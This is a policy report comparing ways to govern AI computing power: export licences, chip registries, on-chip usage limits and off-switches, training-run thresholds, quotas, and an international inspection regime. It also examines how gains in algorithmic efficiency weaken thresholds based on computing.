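Two papers set out much of the thinking behind these proposals. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips record their own work so that inspectors could find developers who broke limits on training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argued more generally that governments can detect large computing sites, deny people chips and measure computing power, all of which is much harder with data or algorithms. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of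 AI Compute* (2026) recounts their warning that these powers could also expose private information and concentrate control in a few hands.

### A registry of chips and owners

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip registry. Factories would report how many advanced chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identifier, and the registry would record its owner, location, declared use and every transfer. Customs officers could then seize unregistered chips.

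If a data centre in Johor buys 1,000 H200s and resells 300 of them to a company in Jakarta, the licence file describes only the original sale. The registry would list the Jakarta company as the owner of the 300. If nobody had reported the resale, it would still list the Johor company, which would have to explain where the chips went.

Much of the information needed to register existing chips is already available. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. New chips would be easier to register, because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced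 than 14 nanometres in 2023.

A registry doesn't block any sale, and a dishonest owner can file a false entry. But unlike export licensing, it would also cover chips that never leave the United States. That makes it more useful for safety. It also makes it more dangerous, because a list of every large computing site would help an oppressive government decide whose equipment to seize.

### Controls built into the hardware

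Licences and registries both depend on people telling the truth. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce some rules themselves.

A usage limit gives each chip an allowance of operations, which falls as the chip works. To top it up, the owner needs a code signed by whoever controls the scheme. In one design, by the researcher James Petrie, up to 10,000 small security circuits on the chip each check for the code and stop working without it. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up

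10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors on an H100. A version described by RAND, an American research organisation, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

Remote disabling can use the same mechanism. The controller stops issuing codes, and the chip runs out of allowance. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can load each code by hand.

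Proof of workload is meant to show what a chip did. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used. An inspector reruns a few segments of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. In Shavit's version, the chips also store a digital fingerprint of each copy, so the developer can't alter the record afterwards.

Ansari's feasibility study rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from ready to use to speculative. Nearly all the ready-to-use mechanisms, such as billing records, electricity meters, site inspections and export controls, work from outside the chip. Registries and location checks need engineering but no new science. Secure on-chip meters, off-switches and proof of workload still need research. A system in which chips won't start a training run until several governments approve it is speculative.

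The H100 already counts its own operations, but its makers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software. Petrie estimated that a firmware-based usage limit could be ready within a year. Such a limit would probably deter an ordinary company more than a government laboratory with physical access to the chip. Ansari argues that the controls needn't be unbreakable if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. Even a state would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious, because every chip would have it.

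Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips. If work started in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects the small group of countries that dominates chipmaking to lose its leverage between about 2032 and 2036, so the controls might arrive too late. These dates and ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, without tests or a survey of engineers.

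The political objection may be harder to overcome. Whoever holds the signing keys could shut down another country's data centres in a trade dispute, and so could anyone who stole them. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring the consent of most or all of a group of governments. Without a safeguard like this, many buyers would have good reason to prefer a slower Chinese chip with no off switch.

### Reporting and approval of large training runs

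A government can also regulate what developers do with chips rather than the chips themselves. These rules usually apply above a certain number of training operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report incidents.

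Some proposals go further and would ban the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would set the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

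If developers run H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, the thresholds translate as follows.

| Operations | Rule or proposal | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 325 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 32,500 |
| 10^27 | Ban in two other proposals | 325,000 |

Training rules reach domestic developers directly, cost little to run, and apply to the model, which is closer to the danger than the chip is. But Ansari points out that the EU and the earlier American rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, while the 32,500 chips in the table would cost around $1 billion at Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The fine would do little to deter a company that can buy that many chips, though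 the publicity might.

Rahman also finds that developers could spread training over many small sites, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

Requiring approval before a training run is stricter than requiring a report because officials can refuse. It also gives them the same opportunities for delay and favouritism as export licensing, in this case over domestic companies. A large developer with a compliance department might welcome the requirement because it would hinder smaller rivals.

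### National quotas

Quotas limit the total number of chips and leave the market or a national government to divide them up. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries' imports at about 49,900 H100s each. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a quota on production, in which chipmaking countries would agree on a total and share it among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production limits for controlled drugs.

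Counting chips is simple and requires co-operation from only a few manufacturers. But a total doesn't show how people use the chips. A country that put its whole import quota of 49,900 H100s into one data centre could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 59 days.

A production quota would affect American developers too. It would also raise prices, so the richest AI companies might get the chips while universities went without. Governments would then come under pressure to decide who should get chips, which would be very similar to licensing.

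### An international regime

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine most of these tools in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", meant to stop training above an agreed limit. An international body would set the limits and keep the registry. National agencies would still issue export licences, but they would follow shared lists of controlled chips and approved classes of buyer. Inspectors would audit factories and data centres, and member states could demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site.

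The design borrows from arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and its inspectors have exposed secret programmes, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries co-ordinate export controls, is closer to chip licensing, but it has no inspectors, its rules aren't binding, and China isn't a member.

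Al Ramiah and colleagues openly assume that political will, international co-operation and public demand will appear, and that the technical safeguards will be ready in time, which are the hardest parts of the problem. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited, because border guards can't detect GPUs by their radiation as they can uranium.

Scher and colleagues describe a strict version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would let nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. BIS's remote-access rule begins at about 47 times that much computing power. Running at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian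 abuse. They think the danger of human extinction justifies this, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

Even willing governments would have to find chips that members didn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or an office block, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

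Their figures are more worrying when compared with the training thresholds. The 10,000 chips could complete a 10^26 run in about 290 days, and the 100 in the container could complete a 10^24 run in the same time. A treaty with a lower limit therefore requires inspectors to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap, who also worked on the Pause Button proposal, and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who hides a site could defeat methods that would find an ordinary one.

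### The tools side by side

The first table compares when each tool applies and what officials could know and do.

| Tool | When it applies | What officials can learn | Can they act after the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Before export and some later transfers | Declared buyer, quantity and use | They can refuse more chips |
| Registry | From factory to scrapyard | Owner, location and transfers | Only by using other powers |
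| Hardware controls | While the chip runs | Operations performed, perhaps the type of work | Yes, by withholding codes |
| Training rules | Before, during or after a run | Developer, computing used, test results | They can stop a run but not recall a published model |
| Quotas | At manufacture or import | Totals by maker or country | They can only cut later quotas |
| International regime | Throughout | Most of the above, at declared sites | Yes, inspectors can have a site shut down |

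The second covers what each tool would require, and how officials could misuse it.

| Tool | Who must co-operate | Running cost | Missing technology | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Sellers, and foreign governments for inspections | Moderate, plus delays for companies | None for licensing itself | Favours for friends, approvals as trade concessions |
| Registry | Chipmakers and every later owner | Moderate | Identities that nobody can forge | Surveillance and seizure |
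| Hardware controls | Chip designers and whoever holds the keys | Probably low once developed | Secure meters, off-switches and proof of workload | Shutting down a rival's computers |
| Training rules | Developers and cloud companies | Low for reports, higher for approvals | Independent checks on reported figures | Protection for established companies |
| Quotas | A few makers or exporting countries | Low | None for counting | Rewards for allies |
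| International regime | The United States, China and most chipmaking countries | High, with inspectors permanently on site | Ways to find small hidden sites | Spying, and strong members policing weak ones |

Licensing's great advantage is that it is already in place. It needs no treaty or new kind of chip, and a government can use it to refuse a sale immediately. Its weakness is that the government loses most of its control once the chip has been delivered.

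### Foreign buyers and domestic developers

An American company that buys 100,000 H200s for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, whatever it plans to train. Ansari therefore rates export controls as a strong fit for relations between two countries, such as the United States and China, and a poor one for domestic regulation. Leaving out domestic companies is not a flaw if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but if the aim is to prevent accidents with powerful AI, export controls miss many of the developers most likely to build it.

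American developers face other rules, including California's, but at the federal level they have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. The accord sets no legal penalty for a developer that breaks it, whereas a data centre in Malaysia can lose its chip supply for renting to a prohibited customer.

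One reply is that licences could impose safety duties on foreign buyers. BIS already makes these buyers describe their security and name remote users, and its H200 terms restrict what some of them may do with model weights. BIS could also require a buyer in Abu Dhabi to report any training run above 10^26 operations, test the finished model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft. The buyer would probably accept these terms to get the chips.

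Adding AI safety duties to chip licences could do some good in countries with no AI law of their own. But BIS would need staff who could assess safety tests as well as shipping documents. The duties would also be hard to defend to a foreign government while American companies were exempt, since a buyer could reasonably ask why the same model is considered dangerous only outside the United States. If Congress imposed the same duties at home, licence conditions would be a sensible way to extend them to foreign users of American chips. Otherwise, the conditions would look like a way to handicap foreign competitors.

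### Licences that depend on other tools

Licensing works best as a way for a government to require other measures. A chip designer has little reason to add a feature that some customers dislike, and a foreign data centre has little reason to let in auditors. Both may agree if a licence depends on it. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS could make many of the checks they propose a condition of export.

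BIS could license the 1,000 H200s for Johor on condition that the owner registers every chip and each chip passes a weekly location check. If 30 chips stopped responding, the owner would have a few days to explain why or show them to an inspector. If it couldn't, BIS would hold up its next delivery. The licence lets BIS penalise the owner, the registry lists the chips that should respond, and the weekly check helps inspectors decide when a visit is worthwhile.

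An off-switch would strengthen the threat, because BIS could stop the chips already in Johor without waiting for the next order. It would also make mistakes more harmful. A broken network cable might shut down an honest customer's work, so the owner would need time to appeal before the chips stopped.

Licence conditions like these could also change the chips sold in the United States. If Nvidia had to put secure meters in the chips it exports, it might find it cheaper to put them in every chip than to make two versions. American regulators would then have the hardware for domestic rules, though they would still need a law to use it. But Nvidia has made special chips for export before, so it might do so again.

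Avellar and Grunewald also see export checks as practice for international agreements, since inspectors could test their methods on a small scale first. The technology might transfer fairly easily, but China would have little reason to believe a location report that Nvidia produced for BIS. A treaty would need equipment that both sides could examine, and American data centres would have to accept the same checks as Chinese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement.

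Licensing and a treaty also have different purposes. The United States licenses chips partly to stay ahead of China, whereas under a treaty both countries would accept the same limit. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, export controls would remain, but members would use them together against countries that refused to join.

### Why better algorithms weaken every threshold

A threshold in operations or TPP stands in for what a government really cares about, which is what an AI system can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after n years a developer needs only

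operations needed = operations today ÷ g^n.

Estimates of g vary widely. Older studies put it at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, compares models across many tests and estimates g at about 6. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, puts it between 16 and 60 for developers matching an ability that someone else has already reached. A critic replied that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of computing power to compensate for poor methods.

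The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

At the middle rate, a model that needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days now would need about 900 in two years and 150 in three. Satellites would not reliably detect a group of 900, and a Chinese company could rent 150 abroad without coming near BIS's remote-access threshold.

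Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A rule that covered only models above that threshold would have missed most of them. Similarly, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much computing as the last, but GPT-5, released in 2025, did not.

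Part of the reason is that developers now do more after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let it work longer on each question. Running models has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 77% more of this work. A Chinese company could get much of that improvement from its licensed H200s without importing more chips.

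Regulators can lower their computing thresholds, and the European Commission can do so without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. But ordinary developers are also using more computing every year, so a lower threshold would cover many harmless projects. Some experts have advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations.

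Another option is to measure something besides computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he didn't say where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a researcher at the evaluator METR, speaking personally, who thought this much better than counting computing power alone because it picks up efficiency gains.

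Kaplan objected that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 on an index of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models with other checks, including external auditors working inside the companies. That would be more accurate, but the tests have to wait until a model exists, while officials can count chips in advance.

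Efficiency gains weaken licensing less when its purpose is to preserve a lead than when it is to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's computing power. If both become six times as efficient, the Chinese developer still has a tenth, but it can build better models than before. A model good enough to help with a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American company has a better one.

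Limits on chips might also slow the improvement of algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test ideas. Barnett (2025) catalogued past innovations and found that even severe caps on computing would have allowed about half of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) suggests that limits would have more effect, because in its model slower growth in spending on computing also slows algorithmic progress. But the model excludes by assumption the case that would worry regulators most, in which AI keeps improving through software alone. Export licences can slow algorithmic progress in this way only in the countries they target, and Chinese laboratories can still use any method that researchers elsewhere publish.
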